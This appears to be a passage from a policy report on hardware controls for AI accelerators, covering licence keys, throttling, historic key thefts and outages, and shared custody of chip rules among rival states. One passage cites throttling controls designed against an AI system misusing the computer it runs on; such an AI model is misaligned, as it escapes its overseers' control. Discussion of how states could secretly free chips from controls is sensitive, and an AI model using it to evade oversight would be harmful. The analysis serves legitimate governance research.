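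A quorum of three governments could not consider 23,000 requests a second, so in normal times each would have to rely on a server that approved requests automatically under agreed rules. An attacker who changed the rules on three of these servers could get licences signed without stealing a key. If each licence carried three separate signatures, the servers would produce about 69,000 signatures a second. A threshold scheme could combine each licence's three signatures into one, but the servers would have to cooperate on every licence.

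Limiting the signing rate, as Anderson and Fuloria recommend for meters, would do little to expose someone who stole a chip-signing key. A thief with 10,000 smuggled chips would need about 230 signatures a second, which would add only 1% to the normal load.

The 2024 firmware scheme is easier to protect because each chip needs only one licence at a time and the authorizer can predict what each licence will contain. With licences of just under eight days, a million chips would use about 47 million a year. The authorizer could produce them all in 13 hours on a machine that signs 1,000 a second, then return the machine to its vault and release the licences gradually from an ordinary server. A thief who broke into that server could steal up to a year's licences for particular chips but could not make new ones.

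One signature covering all the requests from a chip or a whole data center might combine the two approaches. In the embedded design, each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own request was covered. Another option is an offline key that approves a new online key every month, so that a stolen online key would soon stop working. The blocks would then have to check two signatures and be able to tell reliably when the month was over. Petrie describes neither option, and both would complicate a circuit that he has deliberately kept small.

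### Many small checks or one guarded processor

The chip itself can also fail. Ansari compares three ways of building the meter that a licence depends on. Petrie's off-switch spreads thousands of small blocks over the chip. Flexible guarantees, which Petrie and Aarne helped to design, put the checks in one extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The third, and cheapest, reuses the performance counters that accelerators already have.

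Ansari finds that the small blocks provide redundancy, but each is physically exposed. The enclosed processor is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure. All the chip's communications pass through it, so it might also slow the chip, though nobody has measured by how much. The existing counters are the weakest against a determined opponent because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies and enclosed processors for international agreements.

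"Single point of failure" has a narrower meaning in this comparison than in the argument about outside keys, because the failure of an enclosed processor disables one chip, while the failure of the licence authority can disable every operator's whole fleet. Spreading 10,000 blocks over a chip does not reduce the second risk, because all the blocks depend on the same authority.

Adding more blocks also makes an accidental lockout more likely. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks, but an honest operator needs nearly all of them to work, because Petrie expects a fault in any part of the chip to spoil the computation. If, for illustration, each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking in a given year, a chip with 1,000 blocks would have about a 0.1% chance of failing that year, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in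 the blocks could prevent legitimate use but says designers can manage the risk with the methods they use for other standard circuits.

His proposal to mix several types of block has the same effect. Some would use different signature algorithms and others no cryptography at all, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not unlock the chip. But a design error in any one type could stop every chip that contained it, so each added type is another way for the chip to fail.

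Judging by experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist electrical probing and voltage attacks. The worry is reasonable, but a fix may be affordable. Even 10,000 blocks, each three times as large, would take up only about 1.5% of an H100. The extra design and testing would probably cost more than the space.

### Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

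An expired licence does not have to stop a chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that a missed check-in should restrict what a chip can do without shutting it down at once. Ansari describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance, which would be enough to save files and run diagnostics but of little use to an operator's customers.

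Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for a less drastic way to restrict a chip than a full shutdown, which they call a single point of failure that also harms harmless work on the same machine. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran language models. Making a large cache on the chip eight times slower to respond cut text generation speed by 80% but slowed prompt processing by only 3%. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its usual capacity had almost exactly the opposite effect. Six other programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, generally slowed much less than the language models.

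The controls also act quickly. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, or roughly 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error.) Nobody has tested the controls on a real chip, and newer accelerators may respond differently.

Ma and colleagues designed their controls for an AI system that misuses the computer it runs on, and they don't specify who would trigger the controls. If an outside authority triggered them, the chip would still have to verify that authority's signature, so throttling would still require a governance key. But throttling reduces the damage a thief or an outage could cause, because an operator whose chips dropped to 20% of their normal speed could keep its most important services running.

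The benefit would be smaller for an AI cloud company than for a general-purpose data center, because the controls are designed to slow the work it sells. If its chips were normally 60% busy and fell to 20% of capacity, it could handle only a third of its usual requests. A generous fallback would also benefit smugglers. At 20% of normal speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 2,000, while at RAND's 1% they would do the work of 100. A regulator might reasonably start with a mild restriction and tighten it over several weeks, which would give honest operators time to restore contact and eventually leave smugglers with little computing power.

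### What an outside key adds to the vendor's key

Operators already trust the vendor's firmware-signing key, which a thief could use to approve firmware that shuts down their chips. Anderson and Fuloria similarly observed that meter manufacturers had to build in a key for software updates anyway. A governance key should therefore be judged by how much it adds to a risk that operators have already accepted.

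How much an outside key adds to the risk from theft depends mainly on whether it can stop chips. An "off" key held by a second organisation would give attackers a second target. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one being stolen would rise from 1% to just under 2%. The "off" key would also be easier to abuse, because the thief would not need the operator to install anything. A stolen licence key would add much less to the operator's risk and would mainly harm the government that wanted the restriction.

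The existence of a firmware key does not justify the new dependence that short licences create, because an outage affects the two differently. If a vendor lost its firmware key, every chip already in service would continue to run. An operator can also try a firmware update on a few machines and wait weeks before installing it on the rest. A licence that expires twice a day does not allow this caution, and the fleet needs the authorizer to renew it 730 times a year.

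Recovery is also harder, at least with the embedded design, because Petrie's security blocks have no way to cancel a key that is no longer safe. The H100's startup protection does include this feature, called key revocation, according to the product description that Petrie quotes. In the firmware scheme, the vendor could replace the public key with an update, and an operator whose chips were about to stop would have a strong reason to install it.

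Outside keys do add attack surface, but this objection is often exaggerated, since a licence key gives an attacker few ways to hurt an operator that the firmware key does not already provide. The objection about single points of failure is much stronger. It applies to any licence that would expire before its holders could repair a serious outage, and to Petrie's embedded design at any licence length, because of what happens after a power cut.

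## What past key thefts and central outages show

No licence key for AI accelerators is in use, so none has been stolen. But attackers have stolen or misused other signing keys, and central services that check permissions have failed. Investigators and the companies involved have described many of these cases in enough detail to show how far the damage spread and how long repairs took.

### Signing in someone else's name

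DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates confirming which public key belongs to which website. Browsers accepted its signature for any site. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google's sites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. For weeks somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

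DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but the intruder could sign with them without taking them out, because he controlled the servers that sent signing requests to the HSM and staff had left at least some of the keys switched on. One group of keys, for card payments in shops, could be switched on only with a smartcard, which reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. The intruder had broken into the server for those keys too, but he could not have signed anything with them while they were switched off. A key that signs chip licences all day can't be protected this way because it has to stay switched on.

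DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticized in *Operation Black Tulip*. The false Google certificate became public knowledge on 28 August, and the remaining false certificates stopped working on 1 September, 53 days after the intruder issued the first.

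By then nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, because the intruder had tampered with the logs and a false certificate could look almost identical to a real one. All the affected authorities' certificates had to be cancelled, including those on Dutch government websites. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace them. DigiNotar went bankrupt. A licence authority whose key had been misused might face the same choice between tolerating false licences and cancelling everyone's.

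In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, began reading email with a Microsoft key from 2016. The key signed tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open corporate and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group could reach practically any Exchange Online account. The group broke into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

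The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after the department's warning and 40 days after the first known use. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft but still did not know how the group got the key when the board finished its review.

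Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. Regular replacement limits the damage from an unnoticed theft, so stopping it to prevent outages made a theft potentially more damaging. A licence authority would face the same pressure to avoid replacing keys, since a botched key change could stop its customers' chips.

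Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, but this contains a theft only if every chip rejects the keys meant for other batches. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but some of its software failed to distinguish between them. Petrie's embedded design should be less prone to this mistake, because each block holds only one key.

### Keys that vendors lost

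Google's analysts connected Storm-0558 to the group behind a 2011 theft from RSA, a security company. RSA's SecurID tokens generated login codes for tens of millions of users, and the thieves took secret keys used to make those codes. RSA later acknowledged that attackers had used the stolen material against Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, and offered customers replacement tokens. This is a close precedent for theft from an outside key holder, because RSA's customers could be exposed through secrets their supplier held, however well they guarded their own networks.

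In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two certificates, with their private keys, for signing Windows drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates. Nvidia has not reported losing the keys that sign its GPU firmware, a loss that would have been far more serious for cloud companies.

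The group also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia had added the limit so that more cards would go to gamers. Even this fairly modest restriction became part of an extortion attempt, and smugglers and foreign intelligence services would have much stronger reasons to go after a key that unlocks AI accelerators.

The next case, which the security firm Binarly found and named PKfail, began with manufacturers' carelessness with Secure Boot keys. Secure Boot is a feature of PCs and servers that lets only software with an approved signature start the machine, and a platform key controls who can change the list of approved signers. Manufacturers are supposed to create their own platform keys in an HSM. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* reports that some instead shipped machines with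 test keys left in the firmware, even though many of these keys carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly's *PKfail* reports that hundreds of products used a test key from one firmware supplier, American Megatrends, and the private half of that key had leaked. TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* reports that the list of affected devices had almost 900 entries, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

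Someone with the leaked key and access to such a machine could run malicious software before the operating system started, or disable the machine permanently. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, describes these as possible consequences but does not report any actual cases. Owners could fix the problem with a firmware update, if the manufacturer still provided one.

Owners have no such remedy when the flaw is in a key fixed in hardware. Intel's Boot Guard, another startup protection, relies on a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key that is fused into the machine. Several manufacturers' Boot Guard keys have leaked. According to slides from a conference of the UEFI Forum (2025), the industry body behind the firmware standard, machines remain vulnerable years later because nobody can change the fingerprint. Petrie's security blocks would have the same weakness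 because their public keys are wired in.

### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

Since 1994, US law has required telephone carriers to be able to tap calls when investigators have a court order. In 2024, American officials found that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several carriers. In November of that year, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about surveillance that US courts had ordered. The White House later said that nine American carriers were affected.

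The official statement on this hack establishes that the hackers obtained information about wiretap requests, but not that they used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls. Opponents of backdoors often go further and cite the hack as proof that China turned America's own wiretaps against it. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before they finished.

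The intrusion is still the best support for Reber's warning that hostile states will exploit functions that governments require. The carriers ran these systems themselves, under a public law, for the government's benefit. For chip controls, the closest parallel is the register of chip locations and users that the Chip Security Act would allow. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn whom the United States suspects, and a register of chips to learn where other countries do their most important computing, without disabling anything.

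### Failures without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows. According to Microsoft, the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the company's installations to come back online.

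The CrowdStrike outage happened because the company's software supplied 20 inputs to a component that expected 21. Nobody stole a key and no outsider tampered with the update, so better protection for a signing key would not have helped. A licence authority could make an equally simple mistake, such as issuing licences that chips could not read.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 looked more like the failure of a licence server. Requests to Google's cloud depend on a system called Service Control to check that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's explanation of how that system failed:

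1. On 29 May engineers added a new check and introduced it region by region, but nothing during this rollout triggered the part of the code that contained a bug.
2. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.
3. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40.
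4. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all needed.

Some products took longer to recover, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists 7 hours and 27 minutes from start to full resolution. The status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for Google's first report.

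BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that the outage did not directly affect computing resources that were already running, because the checks applied to new requests. A chip would need a licence for work in progress too, though a chip with several hours left on its licence would have kept running. Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, but a licence scheme meant to stop smugglers can't do the same.

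The authorizer could also be overloaded, as the database was. If all the licences in Petrie's example ran out during an outage, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion new licences. At its normal rate of 23,000 signatures a second, the authorizer would take about 12 hours to issue them once it was working again. It would therefore need far more capacity than it used on an ordinary day.

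Another outage, on 20 October 2026, shows how redundancy can fail. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to an underground cable fault that cut power to one of the three zones in its London region while a second supply was disconnected for repairs. Two controllers should have started the generators, but both ran the same faulty logic and detected a supply that was no longer connected to the building. The batteries ran out within minutes. Utility power returned to the data halls 80 minutes after the servers went down, but Google needed 6 hours and 8 minutes to restore most customers' work. The other two zones also had trouble, partly because some regional services depended on components in the zone that lost power.

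The second controller was useless because it had the same fault as the first. A single fault could likewise affect all key holders who use the same model of hardware security module (HSM).

Petrie's chips would have restarted after this power cut with no allowance. If the licence authority had been somewhere else, the chips could have renewed their licences once the network returned at 8:45 that morning, while Google was still repairing its storage, so licensing might have added little delay. If the authority's only servers had been in the zone that lost power, a local failure would have interrupted licensing for every operator in the scheme.

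These recovery times give a rough guide to how long licences should last. One-day licences, with their 12-hour margin, would have outlasted either Google outage. To survive a ten-day repair like CrowdStrike's, licences would need to last about three weeks. That estimate is cautious, because a licence authority would have far fewer machines to fix than CrowdStrike's customers did, but it holds only if the chips never lose power.

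### The internet's root key

One outside key has a much better record. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and since 2010 a signing key at its root has let computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages the key through its IANA department, so almost everyone who depends on it relies on an outsider. If its signatures expired, computers that check them would reject the answers, so the system fails closed.

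ICANN keeps the private key in HSMs at two guarded sites, one in California and one in Virginia, and staff normally use it about four times a year in ceremonies that anyone can watch online. Unlocking an HSM requires at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site, none of whom work for ICANN. IANA (2026) announced the key's sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, covering the period to 30 November 2025. Such an audit examines the organisation's controls and might miss a secret copy of the key, but nobody has reported a compromise.

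The root key signs very little. At each ceremony it normally produces about nine signatures, each covering around ten days of the coming quarter. These signatures authenticate a second key, which the company Verisign uses to sign the root's contents day to day. When a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by a few days in February 2020, internet users noticed nothing, because the existing signatures were still valid. Petrie's example requires more signatures in one second than the root key would make in 600 years at its usual rate.

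The record therefore supports keeping a rarely used key offline, but it is weak evidence that anyone could protect a busy licence server equally well. It also gives some support to a two-level design, where an offline key regularly approves a short-lived online one, as the DNS root has done since 2010. Petrie's 2024 firmware scheme could resemble the ceremonies even more closely, because its authorizer can sign licences months ahead.

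Apple's system for approving iPhone updates has a workload closer to that of a licence authority. When an iPhone installs a new version of its operating system, it sends Apple a unique ID and a random number, and Apple's server signs a permission for that phone and that installation. Apple has done this for more than a decade without a known theft of the signing key. But an iPhone needs the permission only for an installation, so it keeps running its current version if the server is unavailable.

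Even the DNS root key has been hard to replace. ICANN postponed the first change by a year, to October 2018, and reported minimal disruption when it happened. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the plan was to change the key every three years, but the pandemic interfered. ICANN created another key in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were reaching the end of their supported life, according to slides for NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group.

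The current key appeared in the root in January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN said the change went as planned, though some systems were affected. The old key stays valid until 11 January 2027. This careful replacement took 21 months with nobody trying to exploit the old key, and it was possible only because computers could receive the new one through software.

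### Inside and outside holders

In the table, a holder is "inside" if it ran the service that failed or was broken into, and "outside" if other organisations depended on its key or software for their own systems.

| Case | Who held the key or system | Position | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificate authority | Outside | About 300,000 users | 53 days from the first false certificate |
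| RSA, 2011 | Vendor | Outside | Tokens used by tens of millions of people | Replacement tokens |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Vendor | Outside | Windows users; number unknown | Users had to block the certificates |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Operator | Inside | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | 40 days from first known use |
| PKfail, 2024 | Firmware supplier | Outside | Almost 900 devices listed | Firmware updates, where available |
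| US carriers, 2024 | Carriers, as the law required | Inside | Nine carriers | No full official account |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Vendor | Outside | 8.5 million computers | About ten days for 99% |
| Google, June 2025 | Operator | Inside | Customers worldwide | 40 minutes to about 7.5 hours |
| Google, October 2026 | Operator | Inside | Mainly one region | About 6 hours |

Five of the nine holders were outside and four were inside, so the cases do not show that outsiders are more careless. Google and Microsoft are among the most capable operators in the world, and both failed with systems entirely under their own control. An operator that refuses an outside key can still suffer failures in its own keys and permission checks. The sensible security objection is that an outside key adds another holder who can fail.

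An outside key holder can harm many unrelated organisations at once. CrowdStrike's mistake disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals because they all used its software. Google's outages affected only Google, its customers and those who relied on them, and a company that also rented from another cloud could move some of its work there. If every cloud used the same licence authority, moving work would not help when that authority failed.

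The outside holder may also be slow to admit a problem. DigiNotar stayed silent for weeks while users in Iran were exposed, and the State Department found the breach at Microsoft only because it had paid for better logs. Operators asked to accept an outside key could reasonably demand a public record of every licence the authority signs, so they could look for misuse themselves.

None of these holders was a regulator, a foreign state or a group of governments. The closest evidence about governments is discouraging but indirect. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, which other attackers used to cause serious damage. The agency had strong reasons to guard these tools. However, the comparison with a key kept in an HSM is imperfect, because the tools were files that many staff needed to use.

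### What a list of failures leaves out

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often keys are stolen. Companies protect thousands of signing keys that never make the news, and nobody publishes a count. Some thefts also go undetected, as the theft of Microsoft's key might have if the State Department had not checked its logs.

The root key's clean record doesn't settle the question either, because one well-guarded key with no known theft is compatible with a wide range of risks, including some that a government would find unacceptable for a national fleet of accelerators. A key with a 1% chance of being stolen each year would have an 85% chance of lasting 16 years without a theft. At 17% a year, the chance would still be about 5%.

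Past cases may also understate the risk if AI lets attackers search for weaknesses with less effort. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but a licence server that takes requests all day would give attackers far more to probe than a key in a vault. A quorum would lose some of its advantage. If each holder's risk rose fivefold, from 1% to 5% a year, losing three keys out of five would become more than a hundred times as likely.

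## Whether shared custody can satisfy states that distrust one another

A quorum makes a key harder to steal, but it appeals to governments mainly because no single state would control the key. Whether it protects them depends on how many signatures a chip needs. If every key holder had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop a chip by refusing, so a country worried about Washington would have to worry about Beijing as well. If one signature were enough, a chip would stop only when every holder refused. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that no one could disable a country's chips unless all of those states agreed.

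Letting any one keyholder license chips answers the sovereignty objection for states that hold a key, because they can always license their own chips, but it also defeats the purpose of most licensing schemes. If the United States and China both held keys, China could license every chip that smugglers brought in. A country without a key, such as Malaysia, would be safer than under a purely American scheme but would still need one keyholder willing to license its chips.

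### Shared rules instead of shared licences

Aarne and Petrie's more ambitious proposal is for chips to enforce agreed rules themselves, without needing anyone's permission for each use. They call the technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A "guarantee processor", sealed with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure, blocks work that breaks the rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed specified safety tests.

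Every chip would have the same rules, so a foreign government could not single out one ministry's machines as it could by refusing a licence. But a chip can enforce only rules about what it can detect, and it cannot detect whether a user searching software for security flaws wants to fix them or exploit them.

The rules would have to change as AI changes. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme works like this:

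1. During assembly, the manufacturer loads each guarantee processor with the public keys of the approvers, which would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. The processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chip locks if its owner has not installed a new set.
4. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules if the full group cannot agree on new ones.

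No system for sharing custody of AI chips' governance keys is in use. In their technical companion report, Petrie and Aarne set a design goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the prototype they mention only measures a chip's power use. Shared control of training runs still had no prototype when Ansari reviewed the field a year later, so the arguments about approval rules have not been tested in trials.

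### Who has to approve a new rule

If every approver must sign, each can block rules aimed at it. But the state least worried about a danger can also decide how strict the rules are, since nothing passes without its consent. Adding approvers makes this more of a problem, because a larger group is more likely to include a state that sees no danger. It also makes negotiations longer. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the approvers to be a small group of powerful states, and suggest that smaller states could share one seat. Those smaller states would then depend on their bloc to defend them.

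Under majority voting, one reluctant state cannot block a safety rule, but the others can also pass rules that harm it. They could slow a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. If a rule needed 67 of 100 votes, a state would need 34 to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives 33, which is one too few. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any rule, which would in effect restore the veto. A state might accept fewer votes if it feared domination by one leading AI power more than being outvoted.

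### The state that frees its own chips

Expiry dates are meant to make owners install new rules. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait for its rivals to install stricter rules and then be the only one still free to do what those rules prohibited. But expiry also means that every chip can stop working if negotiations fail. A state that refused to sign would normally lock its own chips along with everyone else's, which gives it a good reason to compromise.

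In Aarne and Petrie's hardest case, a state can refuse to sign without locking its own chips. Suppose states A, B and C must all sign new rules every three months to keep their chips running. A secretly finds a way around the guarantee processor and frees its own chips. It then negotiates until the last day and refuses to sign. The chips in B and C lock while A's keep running. B and C cannot fix this with an update, because their chips accept only updates that A has signed. They would have to break their own chips' protection, which was designed to withstand governments, or wait for new chips.

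Country A has gained the power to shut down two other countries' computing without stealing anyone's key, so the sovereignty objection still applies to a system meant to answer it.

### Keeping the old rules in force

The simplest remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules. If two signatures are enough, B and C can keep their chips running without A's approval.

B and C would still be at a disadvantage, because their chips would remain under the old rules while A's were free of them. They could not lift those rules, or fix the flaw that A had exploited, without A's signature. Letting B and C lift the rules by themselves would solve this, but then any two states could end the agreement whenever they liked. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

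Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all three states agree on stricter rules, but one signature is enough to extend the old ones. A could sign the new rules in public and an extension in secret, then keep using the old rules in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring two signatures would stop A from doing this alone, but any two states could then threaten to refuse an extension unless the third met their demands. The threat would be most believable if those two had already freed their own chips from the controls.

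Adding approvers does not solve the problem, because any requirement strict enough to prevent secret extensions also makes it easier for some parties to block an extension that the others need.

### Records of what each state has signed

One way to catch secret extensions is to have chips report which rules they are running. But a state could keep some of its chips in a hidden data center and claim they were lost in transit.

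Another option is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The obvious difficulty is that a state could keep a second copy of the key elsewhere. A signature proves that a state signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne say that proving it did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. A state could leave a device off the list of those that hold it.

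Good records would discourage double-dealing, but they would do nothing for B and C when A openly refuses to sign.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

A chip whose rules have expired could fall back to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This ruleset would be a permanent minimum of permitted work, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, as well as models that the authorities had approved as safe.

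This would help B and C greatly. Hospitals and banks could keep using approved models, and A's refusal would mostly stop the development of new ones. If the baseline covered enough ordinary work, the agreement might not need extensions. But major states would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and in the hard case A would continue that research alone.

The minimum would also be difficult to set. A generous one would restrict very little, while a meagre one would make losing the full rules almost as bad as losing the chip. Because nobody can force owners to replace the baseline, a loophole in it could last as long as the chip does. An approved model could turn out to be dangerous years later, with no way to withdraw the approval. Somebody would also have to decide which models qualified, and a state that could approve its own models could evade the agreement.

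### Limits on future rules

States might be more willing to share control if the first set of rules could prohibit certain later ones, such as a rule that made chips report to a government. David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who came up with flexHEGs, treats this as a requirement. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, he says that updates should be able to restrict future policies irreversibly, and that there should be no secret way to shut down an owner's work.

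*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, is much less confident and concludes that early versions probably could not restrict later rules. Engineers would have to define terms such as "kill switch" and "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one in a proposed update, then put the test in a layer of firmware that nobody could correct. A ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state would be even harder, since nearly any rule affects some countries more than others. The states writing the first rules might also decide not to limit themselves.

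A cruder but more practical limit is to make rules that never expire and let owners ignore updates. Owners would then install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. Because the rules would not expire, nobody could lock another country's chips by refusing to sign an update. But the initial rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers nobody had yet discovered, and owners could ignore security fixes. B and C would also still need A's signature to loosen their rules, even after A had freed itself from its own.

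Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. Some governments might think AI development should continue only with the consent of every major power. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research, not those running hospitals or power grids. It would also give a country that was falling behind some leverage over the leader. By accepting it, however, countries that object to foreign control because it can be used for coercion would be agreeing to coerce one another.

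### Checking without stopping

FlexHEGs could instead report whether their owners are following agreed rules, without enforcing them. No state could then lock another's chips, which answers most of the sovereignty objection, though a state that stopped reporting might face sanctions. However, a smuggled chip would keep working.

Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than enforced rules, and they support this with a simple model. Let W be the value to a state of winning a race for AI dominance, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let c be the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating then pays only if

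W × (1 − c) × p > 1.

If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, a state's chance of winning, p, must be above 74% before cheating is worthwhile. When chips only report, the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects cheating, so p should stay fairly close to 50%. When chips enforce the rules, the other side first has to free its own chips, which gives the cheater a longer lead.

The comparison between the two kinds of agreement is more convincing than the numbers. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the 74% threshold falls to 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If winning is still worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement but defeat is worth 0.3 times as much, the threshold is 68%. They justify the 10% risk of catastrophe partly with a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher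 gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Governments would act on their own estimates, which may be very different.

An agreement based only on reporting can also collapse quickly, because every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. Enforced rules would be safer if a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that cheating could win one so quickly.

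### Trusting the device itself

All of these schemes depend on the guarantee processor doing what its designers say. A state has little reason to care how many signatures an update needs if a rival may have built the processor with a way to bypass them.

Publishing the design helps, and projects such as OpenTitan already develop open-source security chips, but experts can miss a subtle weakness in a published design. Cryptographers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the most sensitive parts together, with each side required to justify every choice. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because physical protection is much harder to verify mathematically than software or chip logic.

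If rivals could not work together that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor and every device could contain both. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, for example if the cost of security rose from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

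Either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so pairing protects against secret access but adds another possible kill switch. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the risk of sabotage when several manufacturers supply processors, and suggest that three processors could settle disagreements by majority vote. The rivals would then have to agree on who made the third, which would have the deciding vote whenever their own two disagreed. The paired processors also need an enclosure that both sides trust. One option is to put an enclosure made by one bloc inside one made by the other.

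A sound design is no help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping inspectors from each major bloc at the factories, having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and assigning finished devices to customers at random. They would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough testing. If n devices are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

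1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance of picking at least one compromised device is about 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000, and 95% if there are 3,000. The tests still have to find what is wrong with the device. If they succeeded half the time, the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 would fall to about 39%.

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale cheating, such as secretly equipping a whole data center. It offers little protection against the theft of a powerful AI model, because Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device might be enough for that. It also can't reliably find a mistake in the approved design, since every device in the sample would match that design. Such a mistake could free a whole fleet from control at once, as in the hard case.

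Physical attacks are another unsolved problem. Davidad argues that mathematical proof can make software free of exploitable bugs, but he is less sure about protecting hardware. Petrie and Aarne do not know what it would cost per device to break into the best existing enclosures, but they think governments could probably do it. If each chip took skilled work to break into, a state could remove the outside controls from its chips only slowly, and rivals would have time to notice.

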